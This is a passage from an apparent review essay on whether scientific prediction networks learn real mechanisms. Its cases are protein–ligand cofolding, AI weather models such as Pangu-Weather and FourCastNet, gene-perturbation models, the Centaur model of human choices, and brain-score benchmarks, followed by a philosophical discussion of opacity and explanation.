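They suggest that the inputs cause much of the problem. After 11 mutations, a search for related proteins will probably return the same alignment and templates as before, so most of the network's input stays the same. Training probably adds to the bias because the known structures show ligands that did bind, so a network can do well in training without learning much about what prevents binding. Memorizing a single complex can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four networks also kept a ligand in place in MEK1, a protein complex that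 was not in their training data. But that data included many related proteins, and *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data.

### Biological concepts inside a protein network

Researchers have also examined the internal activity of ESM-2, the network that predicts missing amino acids. Posner and colleagues cite work by Simon and Zou and by Gujral and colleagues that used sparse autoencoders to break this activity into recognisable features. Some matched binding sites and common structural patterns, although the training data had no labels for either.

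These findings concern the parts of the mechanism and their properties, and are not evidence that the network represents the activities by which a site holds a ligand. A network could learn where a certain family of enzymes binds ATP without learning anything about charge. It would do well on natural members of the family but fail on proteins whose binding site had been destroyed, as the co-folding networks did.

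Such knowledge is still useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that searches for new ligands using AlphaFold 2's structures found about as many, and about as good, as searches using experimentally determined structures. In those searches, a separate program scored how well each molecule fitted, using functions inspired by physics.

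### Disturbing the atmosphere

The mechanism of weather is better understood. Air accelerates from high pressure towards low, the Earth's rotation deflects it, and sunlight and condensing water heat it. A physics-based forecast solves equations for these processes. A network such as Pangu-Weather instead learns to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its present state. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

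In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) gave Pangu-Weather situations unlike those in its training data. They started with an average atmosphere, smoother than on any real day, corrected the network's output so that this atmosphere stayed constant, and then disturbed it in one place. The disturbances spread outwards much as they do in theory, although Hakim and Masanam had expected the effects to appear all over the globe at once, since nothing in the training prevented it. For instance, weak, steady heating in the tropics set up a train of waves that reached North America over the following weeks.

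In one test, researchers lowered a pressure surface by 100 metres over part of the North Pacific and left the air there undisturbed. Air should first flow towards the low pressure and then, in the northern hemisphere, turn to the right until it circles the low. In the network's forecast, air was moving inwards at about 5 metres per second after an hour. After three hours the wind was twice as strong and had begun to turn, and after six it blew almost along the lines of equal pressure. This timing is about right, because the plane of a Foucault pendulum's swing turns once in 24/sin φ hours at latitude φ, so at 40 degrees north it makes a quarter turn in about nine hours. On the equator, where the Earth's rotation has no such effect, the forecast wind turned more slowly.

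They also added small areas of low pressure in the tropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) did not develop, but stronger ones became hurricanes. When they removed all the moisture from the air, even a strong one quickly died away. This is the correct response, because real hurricanes get their energy from condensing water.

Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies rather than with the same experiments in a physics-based model, so the agreement is mostly qualitative. The hurricane result also has a simpler explanation, since storms in dry air usually fail in the training data too. The test with still air is more convincing because wind and pressure outside the tropics are nearly always close to balance, so the network can't have seen many examples of a large imbalance correcting itself.

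### The missing butterfly

Errors in the starting conditions limit any forecast. Edward Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere the smallest errors grow fastest, because they affect fast processes such as thunderstorms. Suppose making the errors ten times smaller adds four days to a useful forecast, the next tenfold improvement adds two days, the next one day, and so on, halving each time. Better instruments could then never add more than eight days in total. This limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. If errors of every size instead doubled every day and a half, each tenfold improvement would add another five days, and there would be no limit.

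Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small initial errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues found the same in several other networks (*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, 2026) and traced it to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this idea on a set of equations devised by Lorenz, with eight slow variables, each linked to 32 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design on data from these equations, varying how complete the data were. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals made good forecasts but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step had rapid error growth like that of the true equations, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

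Pangu-Weather has four versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days, and small errors grew slowly. Small errors grew much faster in the one-hour version, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clear-cut than the one with Lorenz's equations, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and so has more chances to add errors of its own. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the error growth only "butterfly-like". It wasn't always largest where rain was falling, and the network produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

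They also trained networks to reconstruct past weather from present weather. One that could forecast 9.1 days ahead could reconstruct 6.5 days back. Such a reconstruction should be practically impossible with the full physics. Suppose a ripple in temperature fades to half its height in an hour as heat spreads. A ripple half as wide fades four times as fast, to a sixteenth of its height in the same hour. A calculation that runs backwards must therefore multiply any error in the narrower ripple by 16 every hour. The networks avoid this growth in error because their training data contain little of the finest detail.

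Newer networks that produce an ensemble of possible forecasts have not fully solved the problem. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on five days of weather from June 2021. In all four, errors spread from small scales to larger ones, as they should. The test of whether errors grow quickly at first was less informative, because at a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the networks started with as much spread between their forecasts as the physics-based ensemble, which left little room for growth. The fourth, NeuralGCM, started with less than a tenth as much, but its spread did not grow quickly.

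Chen and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced the atmosphere's net transfer of kinetic energy from smaller scales to larger ones. The three networks trained purely on data had about the right amount of energy at each scale but did not reproduce the transfer. NeuralGCM, which has equations for large-scale flow built in, reproduced it.

These networks seem to have learned how small processes affect large ones on average, without representing the small processes. The average effect is a real regularity, like the law of how ink spreads, and learning it allows excellent forecasts. But anyone who used Pangu-Weather to work out whether better instruments would extend forecasts to a month would get the wrong answer.

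### Storms stronger than any in the training data

The equations of motion hold for a storm of any strength, so a network that had learned them should be able to forecast storms stronger than those it was trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a network called FourCastNet, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed from its training data every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, and then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

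The retrained network's forecasts hardly went below 980 hPa. If a forecast started when a storm was already stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. Removing the same amount of data at random did not cause these errors, so they came from the missing storms rather than the smaller data set. The network predicted ordinary weather and the paths of cyclones as well as one trained on all the data, so the usual tests would not have revealed the fault.

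FourCastNet did much better when the researchers removed strong storms in only one ocean from its training data. A version trained without any from the North Atlantic could still forecast some there, apparently using what it had learned from the Pacific. Strong storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but training on them did not help because they get their energy from temperature contrasts rather than condensation. FourCastNet had learned something about tropical cyclones that holds in any ocean, but not how to extend it to storms stronger than those it had trained on.

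Sun and colleagues also checked a law that connects wind and pressure inside a cyclone. Above the layer of air slowed by the surface,

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that depends on latitude. For a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre and 20 degrees north, the surface must slope by about 5.4 metres per kilometre. For a wind of 35 metres per second, it must slope by half as much. ERA5 obeys the law closely. FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even when the network had been trained on all the storms.

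AI weather models have the same problem with extremes other than cyclones. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind was more extreme than anything in the training data for that place and month. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi mostly beat the European forecasting centre's physics-based model on average weather, but did worse on these record-breaking cases. The further an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated it, as if the old record loosely limited their forecasts. Testing only on events that turned out extreme favours a model that predicts extremes too often, so the researchers also selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome, and the physics-based model still did better.

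Those networks give a single forecast, and training rewards them for staying near the average of the possible outcomes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examines newer networks that produce ensembles. For about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the European physics-based ensemble did. Its peak winds were still too weak, perhaps partly because ERA5 itself underestimates cyclone winds. But FGN and another network, GenCast, reproduced how peak wind and lowest pressure vary together, once Chalumeau and colleagues had allowed for errors in the forecast storms' overall strength. FGN's training did not directly enforce this relationship, because it scored errors separately for each variable and place.

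Better data can reduce the error in predicted strength. WeatherNext Cyclones, which also learned from a database of historical cyclones, predicts track, intensity and size a day or more further ahead than leading operational models, according to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*. But neither study removed the strong storms from training, so they show that networks forecast strong cyclones better after training on many, not that they can predict how an unprecedented one would behave.

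That difference matters to people who want to use weather models to invent storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would make it turn west and hit the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They found some, and the invented storm's pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. No observation can confirm such a storm, so planners have to rely on the model's physics.

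### Switching genes on and off

Cells are the hardest case, because biologists know only part of the mechanism. Some genes control how active others are, and a cell's behaviour depends on this regulation. Researchers measure a gene's activity, or expression, by counting the RNA copied from it. Developers have trained several large networks, including scGPT and scFoundation, on such measurements from millions of cells, and said the networks could predict how switching one gene on or off affects the others. Success at predicting the effects of such an intervention would be better evidence that a network has learned the mechanism than success on held-out data from undisturbed cells.

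Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven networks with some deliberately crude rules. In their data, experimenters had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other pairs. One rule simply adds up the separate effects:

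prediction = y_A + y_B − y₀,

where y₀ is a gene's expression in an untreated cell, on a logarithmic scale, and y_A and y_B are its expression after boosting gene A or gene B alone. If these values are 5, 7 and 6, the prediction for the pair is 8. Every network had a substantially larger error than this rule.

The additive rule is accurate because most effects add up. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that only about 4% of the measurements differed clearly from the sum, and these are the ones that would show how genes interact. By definition, the additive rule cannot predict these interactions. The networks could, but none identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change. The no-change rule counts as predicting an interaction whenever the separate effects are large, because its prediction then differs greatly from their sum. For most genes, three of the networks gave practically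 the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had boosted.

Results were similar for single genes that had not been disturbed in the networks' training data. None of the networks consistently beat the average over the disturbances in that data. A simple linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different type of cell performed best. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only slightly, as the causal hierarchy theorem would suggest.

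Posner and colleagues describe evidence from inside the networks that supports the same conclusion. Kendiukhov examined attention in scGPT and a similar network, Geneformer. Attention weights determine how much a network draws on one gene when it processes another. They reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control others.

### Disputes about the gene tests

Other groups have reported similar negative results. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that a simple baseline beat the best networks, and *Systema* reports that simple averages did about as well as three established methods on ten data sets. Earlier claims of success relied on comparisons with weaker methods. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared its new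 network on single genes with a rule that predicts no change, a model that passes effects along an inferred gene network, and an older network called CPA. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that CPA was not designed to predict the effects of disturbing genes that were left undisturbed in the training data.

Their study also has limits. It used only four data sets, all from cell lines grown in the laboratory. Three came from cancer cells, which some developers exclude because they have many mutations. The study also kept experiments in which the target gene may not have been altered. They did ask the networks' developers to check the study's code.

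The choice of metric also matters. The average over past experiments gives the same forecast for every gene, so it can have a small error and still be useless to someone deciding which gene to switch off. If most disturbances put cells under stress and provoke a common response, the average captures that response and nothing specific to any gene. Matching its forecasts to 100 different experiments would therefore work no better than chance. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that large networks do better on the metrics used in several recent benchmarks, and it treats the question as open. Newer work also uses stronger baselines. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, for example, adopts the linear baseline from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

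A better score on a new metric would show that the networks had learned something specific about each gene. To show that they had learned regulation, they would also have to predict interactions between genes, which adding up the genes' separate effects does not capture.

### Why the fields differ

| Field | What networks have captured | What they have missed | Test that exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
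| Proteins | Shapes of natural proteins; usual binding sites | Much of what holds a ligand in place or keeps it out | Altering the binding site |
| Weather | How large disturbances move and grow | Fast growth of tiny errors; storms beyond the training range | Tiny changes to the starting state; removing strong storms from training |
| Cells | Which genes are active together | How genes combine to affect others | Real gene perturbations, compared with simple rules |

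Weather networks have probably learned the most about their mechanism, and the form of their data helps to explain this. They see the atmosphere before and after each step. If the recorded state included everything that affects the next one, it would make no difference whether nature or an experimenter had produced it:

P(next state | state) = P(next state | do(state)).

A network trained only to forecast could then also predict the effects of many interventions, such as removing moisture from the air. ERA5 comes fairly close to this for large-scale weather but not for thunderstorms, which is also where the networks fail. The same physics also applies everywhere on Earth, so a network can learn about storms in one ocean from storms in another.

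Measuring a cell's RNA usually destroys the cell, so the data on undisturbed cells don't include measurements of the same cell before and after a change. They show which genes are active together at one moment, and many different patterns of control could produce that activity. Protein data do contain the results of natural experiments, because every mutation changes the sequence. But natural selection removes most mutations that ruin an important binding site, so the training data contain few examples like those Masters and colleagues used to test the networks.

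Even for weather, the equation covers changes in the state of the atmosphere but not in the rules that govern it. A physics-based model can forecast the winds on a planet that turns half as fast as the Earth, because the rate of rotation is a number in its equations. Pangu-Weather has no input for that number, and all its training data came from the Earth at its present rate of rotation.

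## Does a model that predicts people explain how they think?

Psychologists still disagree about what the parts of a mind are, so they judge a theory largely by how well it accounts for what people do. In 2025 a language model called Centaur accounted for people's behavior better than nearly all the theories its makers compared it with. Critics replied that it fails some simple tests, and that even a model that passed them all might work nothing like a mind.

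### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected the records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as a text that gives the instructions and then, trial by trial, what the participant saw, chose and won. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to predict the choices in these texts. Training left the original parameters fixed and adjusted only an added set, equal to 0.15% of the total.

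They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The score for each choice was

−ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to what the person actually chose. Lower is better, and giving two options equal chances scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and the rival models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%.

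Centaur predicted choices better than 14 models from psychology and statistics in all but one experiment. These included prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risky gains and losses, and reinforcement-learning models, in which each reward changes the value a person attaches to an option. The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, because each of the other models used a single set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adjust to that person. Suppose half the participants repeat their last choice 90% of the time and the other half only 10%. A model with one setting for everybody predicts 50% and scores 0.69. A model that infers each person's habit from the first few trials can lower that to about 0.33 without representing why some people repeat and others switch.

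Binz and colleagues also tested their model on tasks that were absent from the training data. One was a version of the two-step task with magic carpets in place of the original's spaceships. In the original, a participant picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other on 30% of trips. On arrival, the participant picks an alien, who may hand over treasure. If a rare trip ends in treasure, someone who simply repeats successful choices will pick the same ship again, while someone who thinks about the route will pick the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet.

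| New task | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic carpets | The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Maggie's farm | Three options to explore instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The whole type of problem | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The cognitive model did little better on Maggie's farm than assigning all three options equal probability, which scores 1.10. But it had to use parameters from a two-option experiment, while Centaur's training data included tasks with more than three options.

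In a harder test, Centaur had to continue from its own earlier choices rather than a person's. On the two-step task, it repeated rewarded choices in some runs, considered how it had reached the reward in others, and mixed the two strategies in the rest, much as people do. Centaur also correctly predicted 64% of people's moves in economic games, but only 35% of an artificial agent's.

### Where the forecasts fail

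Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the study, told The New York Times that Centaur was the first model to do all these types of task just like a human subject (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*). Bowers and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They found that simple experimental changes made Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways. It recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven. They could also get it to respond in one millisecond, far less time than a signal takes to travel from the eye to the brain. These figures come from O'Grady's (2025) *Science* report, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*.

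These are failures of prediction, regardless of whether Centaur explains how people think. Anyone who used Centaur to find out how many digits people can remember would get the wrong answer. A transformer has access to every digit in its input, so nothing in its design makes it forget. It will reproduce the human limit only if it has learned to during training.

People tend to answer more slowly when their choice is harder to predict. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's uncertainty about each choice accounted for more of the variation in response times than the cognitive models' uncertainty did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) objects that this result largely follows from Centaur's success at predicting choices, since any model with the right choice probabilities would predict response times equally well. The response-time result still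 holds, but it is not independent evidence about how people decide.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed Centaur's input on the four tasks where it had fitted human behavior best. When they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer J, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. When they left only the sequence of choices, it still beat the cognitive models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

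The instruction to answer J is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rest of the text showed a person who had often pressed another key. A good forecaster would soon conclude that this person was not following the instruction. A fairer test would look only at the first choice, or give the same strange instructions to people. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's makers never gave people the text versions of the experiments.

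Xie and Zhu's finding in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur could beat cognitive models when given only sequences of choices, with no description of the task, is harder to dismiss. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were missing. People do tend to repeat their choices, and the standard model of the two-step task has a parameter for this. But predicting from that tendency is a shortcut if the question is how people use the information in the task. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting anyone, and at that stage there are no human choices to extrapolate from.

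Centaur did best on all four tasks when Liu and Ding left the text intact, so it uses more than the sequence. In *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the study had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme. Centaur's makers had not answered Live Science's questions when it published the article.

### What a perfect forecast would leave open

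Bowers thinks that even if a later version of Centaur remembered seven digits and followed every instruction as a person would, it would still explain nothing about the mind. In Bowers's analogy, a digital clock can show the same time as an analogue one without having any of its gears. Better predictions would not answer this objection, because it is about explanation.

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. A serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. The same training could have fitted Centaur to data showing that result, much as epicycles could have traced a square orbit. The trained model makes predictions that could be wrong, as its poor forecasts of the artificial agent show. But its design doesn't explain why people behave as they do rather than in some other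 way.

They also note that the model has 7,000 times as many parameters as there are choices in the data. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because training adjusted only about 105 million parameters, or roughly ten for each choice, and the test on new participants guards against memorisation.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that a good fit doesn't require any training on human choices. They gave ordinary language models a file about the rewards in the two-step task, and the models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, compared with Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). They warn against a strict comparison because they estimated the probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times. A bigger problem is that the file included information about the current trial's reward, which participants don't know when they choose. Without that information, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69,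 close to chance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Centaur's fit is easy to match.

They also scored Centaur against a list of mechanisms that psychologists think people use in the task: learning from each reward, planning with a model of the routes, keeping information in memory, and having limited memory capacity. Centaur got credit only for keeping information in memory. It got none for learning because its parameters do not change during a session, and none for planning because it has no explicit table of routes.

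Both judgements are premature. A transformer can keep a running estimate of each option's value in its internal activity while its parameters stay fixed. It might also represent the routes without being designed to, as the Othello network represents the board. Researchers could look for both with probes and edits. Binz and colleagues propose studying Centaur's internal representations in future work.

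The published paper on Centaur softened the preprint's main claim. The preprint, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (2024), had presented the model as the first real candidate for a unified model of human cognition. The published paper says that the next step is to turn the model into a theory, and gives one small example of how Centaur might help.

In that example, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated good or bad. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formula, then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In those cases, people had preferred a product with fewer good ratings but a good rating from a more reliable expert. The researchers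 therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. This improved the formula's score on a version of the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, from 181.7 to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's 72.5.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur to identify which choices were predictable, but their proposed explanation is the formula. They conclude that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings, though the choices may not be enough to establish this. Counting good ratings gives each expert a weight of 1, and following the best expert is equivalent to weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the formula averages the two scores equally, the weights become 1, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.56. Someone who added up the ratings with those weights would make the same choices. The researchers had tested weighted addition, but only with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

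### Scoring networks against the brain

Two strategies that lead to the same choices might still produce different brain activity, so neuroscientists also compare networks with recordings. A typical comparison in vision research goes as follows:

1. Show an animal many pictures and record how strongly a neuron responds to each.
2. Run the network on the same pictures and record its internal activity, h, at one layer.
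3. Use some of the pictures to fit weights w, so that w · h predicts the neuron's response.
4. Measure how well this works on the remaining pictures.
5. Divide by the best result any model could achieve, since a neuron's response varies even when the picture does not.

If 60% of the variation is predictable and the network predicts 30%, it scores 0.5.

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activity to predict the activity of each brain region in scans of 94 people performing the two-step task. They fitted the weights on two blocks of trials and tested the predictions on a third. Centaur's activity gave better predictions than Llama's, and the variables of a cognitive model did much worse than either. In a second set of scans, of five people reading sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007, with a confidence interval that almost reached zero.

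They conclude that learning to predict behaviour made the network's representations more like the brain's. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that a network and a person may match simply because they receive similar information. If the text says that the participant found treasure, any network that stores this fact can help predict how the brain responds to rewards. The cognitive model's low score is also unsurprising, because a regression can predict more from a large network's activity than from a handful of variables.

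Da Pelo and colleagues also showed ordinary language models an example and had them write down a level of activity for each of 14 brain regions. They report that the results closely resembled real scans. This test is much easier than the one Binz and colleagues used, which was to predict how activity in a single region changes from trial to trial. Suppose four regions usually respond at levels of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and on one trial they respond at 4.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0.5. Repeating the usual levels gives a correlation of 0.95 across the regions, but it cannot predict how any one region changes between trials.

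In vision research, networks of very different kinds often get similar scores. Colin Conwell and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*, compared more than 200 networks with human brain scans. Networks with different architectures and training tasks predicted the scans about equally well when other factors were the same. Part of the reason is the fitting step. If one network's activity is an invertible linear transformation of another's, so that h₂ = Ah₁, then

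w · h₁ = (wA⁻¹) · h₂.

Every forecast available from one network is then available from the other, however differently they compute their activity.

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues argued that high scores can also come from confounds. Suppose a neuron responds only to shape and a network represents only texture. If shape and texture have a correlation of 0.9 in ordinary photographs, the network can predict 81% of the variation in the neuron's response. It would predict none if shapes and textures were paired at random. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had shown in 2019 that people and networks differ in this way, using pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape about 96% of the time, and ResNet-50, a standard network, about 22%.

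James DiCarlo and colleagues, some of whom run a public benchmark called Brain-Score, replied in the commentary *Let's move forward* (2023). They complained that the critics had offered no better model and said they were adding new comparisons with people to the benchmark. This is a reasonable answer if the additions include controlled experiments, because more pictures of the usual kind would not separate the effects of shape and texture.

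Some later results cast doubt on the benchmarks. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks. Larger networks and more data kept improving the match with human behaviour, but the match with neural recordings levelled off. In language research, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found that some earlier studies had split their recordings into training and test data at random. This put many test moments next to training moments, and because brain activity changes slowly, neighbouring moments are similar. A trivial model that encoded only this closeness in time predicted the activity better than language models did. Binz and colleagues avoided the problem in the two-step task by testing on a separate block.

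Defenders of the networks have better evidence from experiments in which researchers used a network to control neurons. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design artificial images that would activate chosen sites in monkeys' visual cortex, and these images often produced stronger responses than natural ones did. The network had predicted the effect of changing the image, although not of changing the brain's circuits.

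Serre and Pavlick discuss a newer network, trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. It predicts responses to new kinds of images and in new animals, and its parameters contain information about the neurons' types, shapes and connections. This is better evidence than a high score alone that the network maps onto real parts of the brain, but Serre and Pavlick say it doesn't show how the circuits compute.

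### Should neuroscience settle for prediction?

The best case for settling for prediction without understanding is medical. Serre and Pavlick list uses where accurate prediction matters most, such as brain stimulation that adapts to a patient with Parkinson's disease and prosthetics that help people walk after a spinal injury. A paralysed patient needs a device that reads the intended movement correctly, whether or not anyone understands how the brain represents it. The essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, published by The Transmitter, notes that the two main American science agencies together spend more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the national arts endowment. It infers that the public pays for useful results and would probably not mind if they came without understanding. There may also be no short account of the brain, in which case waiting for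 one would only delay treatments.

The essay nevertheless favours understanding, because a theory short enough to hold in the mind can be applied in new fields. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles. Their work led to the idea that the brain builds complex features from simple ones, which inspired the convolutional networks that computers use to recognise images. In another theory, people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decide. This theory began in studies of perception and later explained why some neurons fire faster and faster before a decision.

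These successes were picked in hindsight, and plenty of elegant theories have led nowhere. A stronger reason for wanting mechanisms is that treatments are interventions, and changing something that predicts an outcome may not change the outcome. A racing heart may warn of an epileptic seizure without causing it, as a falling barometer warns of a storm, and in that case slowing the heart would not prevent the seizure.

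Prediction could still be enough to guide treatment if researchers had the right data. A network trained on thousands of attempts to stop seizures by stimulating one part of the brain might learn which pulses work without learning the mechanism. If a surgeon then wanted to stimulate a different part, those records might not help, and choosing a target would require knowing where the seizures start and how they spread.

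## Can scientists get an explanation from a model that only predicts?

### Opacity or missing evidence?

Most networks trained to predict are opaque, meaning nobody can follow how they get from input to output. Many philosophers think this limits what scientists can learn from them. The usual reason, given in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), is that people can't easily find out why an opaque model returned a particular result, so they struggle to extract explanations or answers to "what if" questions.

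Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence about how the model relates to the world. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recounts one of her examples, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Counters of two colours sit on a chessboard, and a counter moves if, say, fewer than a third of its neighbours share its colour. The board soon divides into large blocks of one colour, although no counter needed to be in a majority. Someone who doesn't know how the programmer wrote the code can still learn from this how segregation could arise. To learn why a particular city is segregated, they need evidence that its residents moved for such reasons, and not because of discriminatory lending, for example. Such evidence reduces link uncertainty and can turn a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one.

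Her example with strong evidence is a network that Andre Esteva and colleagues trained in 2017 on about 129,000 photographs of skin. It recognised cancer about as well as dermatologists, and doctors already knew a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. Her example with weak evidence is a 2018 network by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski. Given photographs of a gay man and a straight man from a dating site, it picked out the gay man 81% of the time. Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Critics pointed to differences in glasses, facial hair and camera angle. Examining the network's inner workings might show that it relied on glasses, but it couldn't show that hormones shape faces.

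In the skin example, evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer doesn't show that a given network uses the mole's appearance. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues found that surgeons' ink marks beside harmless moles raised another network's cancer scores. Scientists therefore need to know something about the network as well as the disease. Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart made a related objection in 2024. They accepted Sullivan's claim for a weak kind of understanding, such as grasping which things go together, but argued that nobody can use a network they don't understand to explain why a phenomenon occurs.

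### Using a predictor to find hypotheses

Eamon Duede avoided part of this dispute in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) by separating how scientists find a hypothesis from how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and if experiments support the idea, nobody needs to know how the dream produced it. An opaque network can likewise suggest hypotheses for scientists to test.

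One of Duede's cases comes from the mathematics of knots. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a whole number called a knot's signature from a list of geometric measurements. It did much better than chance, which suggested an undiscovered connection, and three of the measurements turned out to matter most. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that

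|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. They then found counterexamples, revised the right-hand side and proved the new version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the network's opacity doesn't weaken it.

Empirical scientists can't prove an explanation, so they have to test it on new data. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes her research with Drew Fudenberg on how people play an unfamiliar game. A standard model assumes that people choose the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent moved at random. A machine-learning algorithm predicted their choices better, so Fudenberg and Liang looked at the games where the algorithm was right and the standard model was wrong. In these games, people behaved as if they disliked risk. Suppose one action pays 100, 20 or 0, depending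 on the opponent's move, and another always pays 35. The first has the higher average, 40, but a cautious player takes the second. When Fudenberg and Liang added risk aversion to the standard model, it predicted the existing data as well as the algorithm did and continued to predict well in new games.

Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan used a similar approach to study how judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Their algorithm predicted the decision from the defendant's mugshot. A second program gradually altered artificial faces to change the predicted chance of detention, and volunteers described the differences. These descriptions led to the hypothesis that judges are more likely to release defendants who look well groomed or heavy-faced. The correlation alone doesn't show that grooming sways judges, because well-groomed defendants may differ in other ways that a judge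 notices. To test this, researchers would have to vary the grooming and keep the rest of the case the same.

Liang points out that people still had to recognise the pattern in each of these economic examples. A regularity that nobody can put into words would be hard to turn into a hypothesis this way.

### What a faithful explanation leaves out

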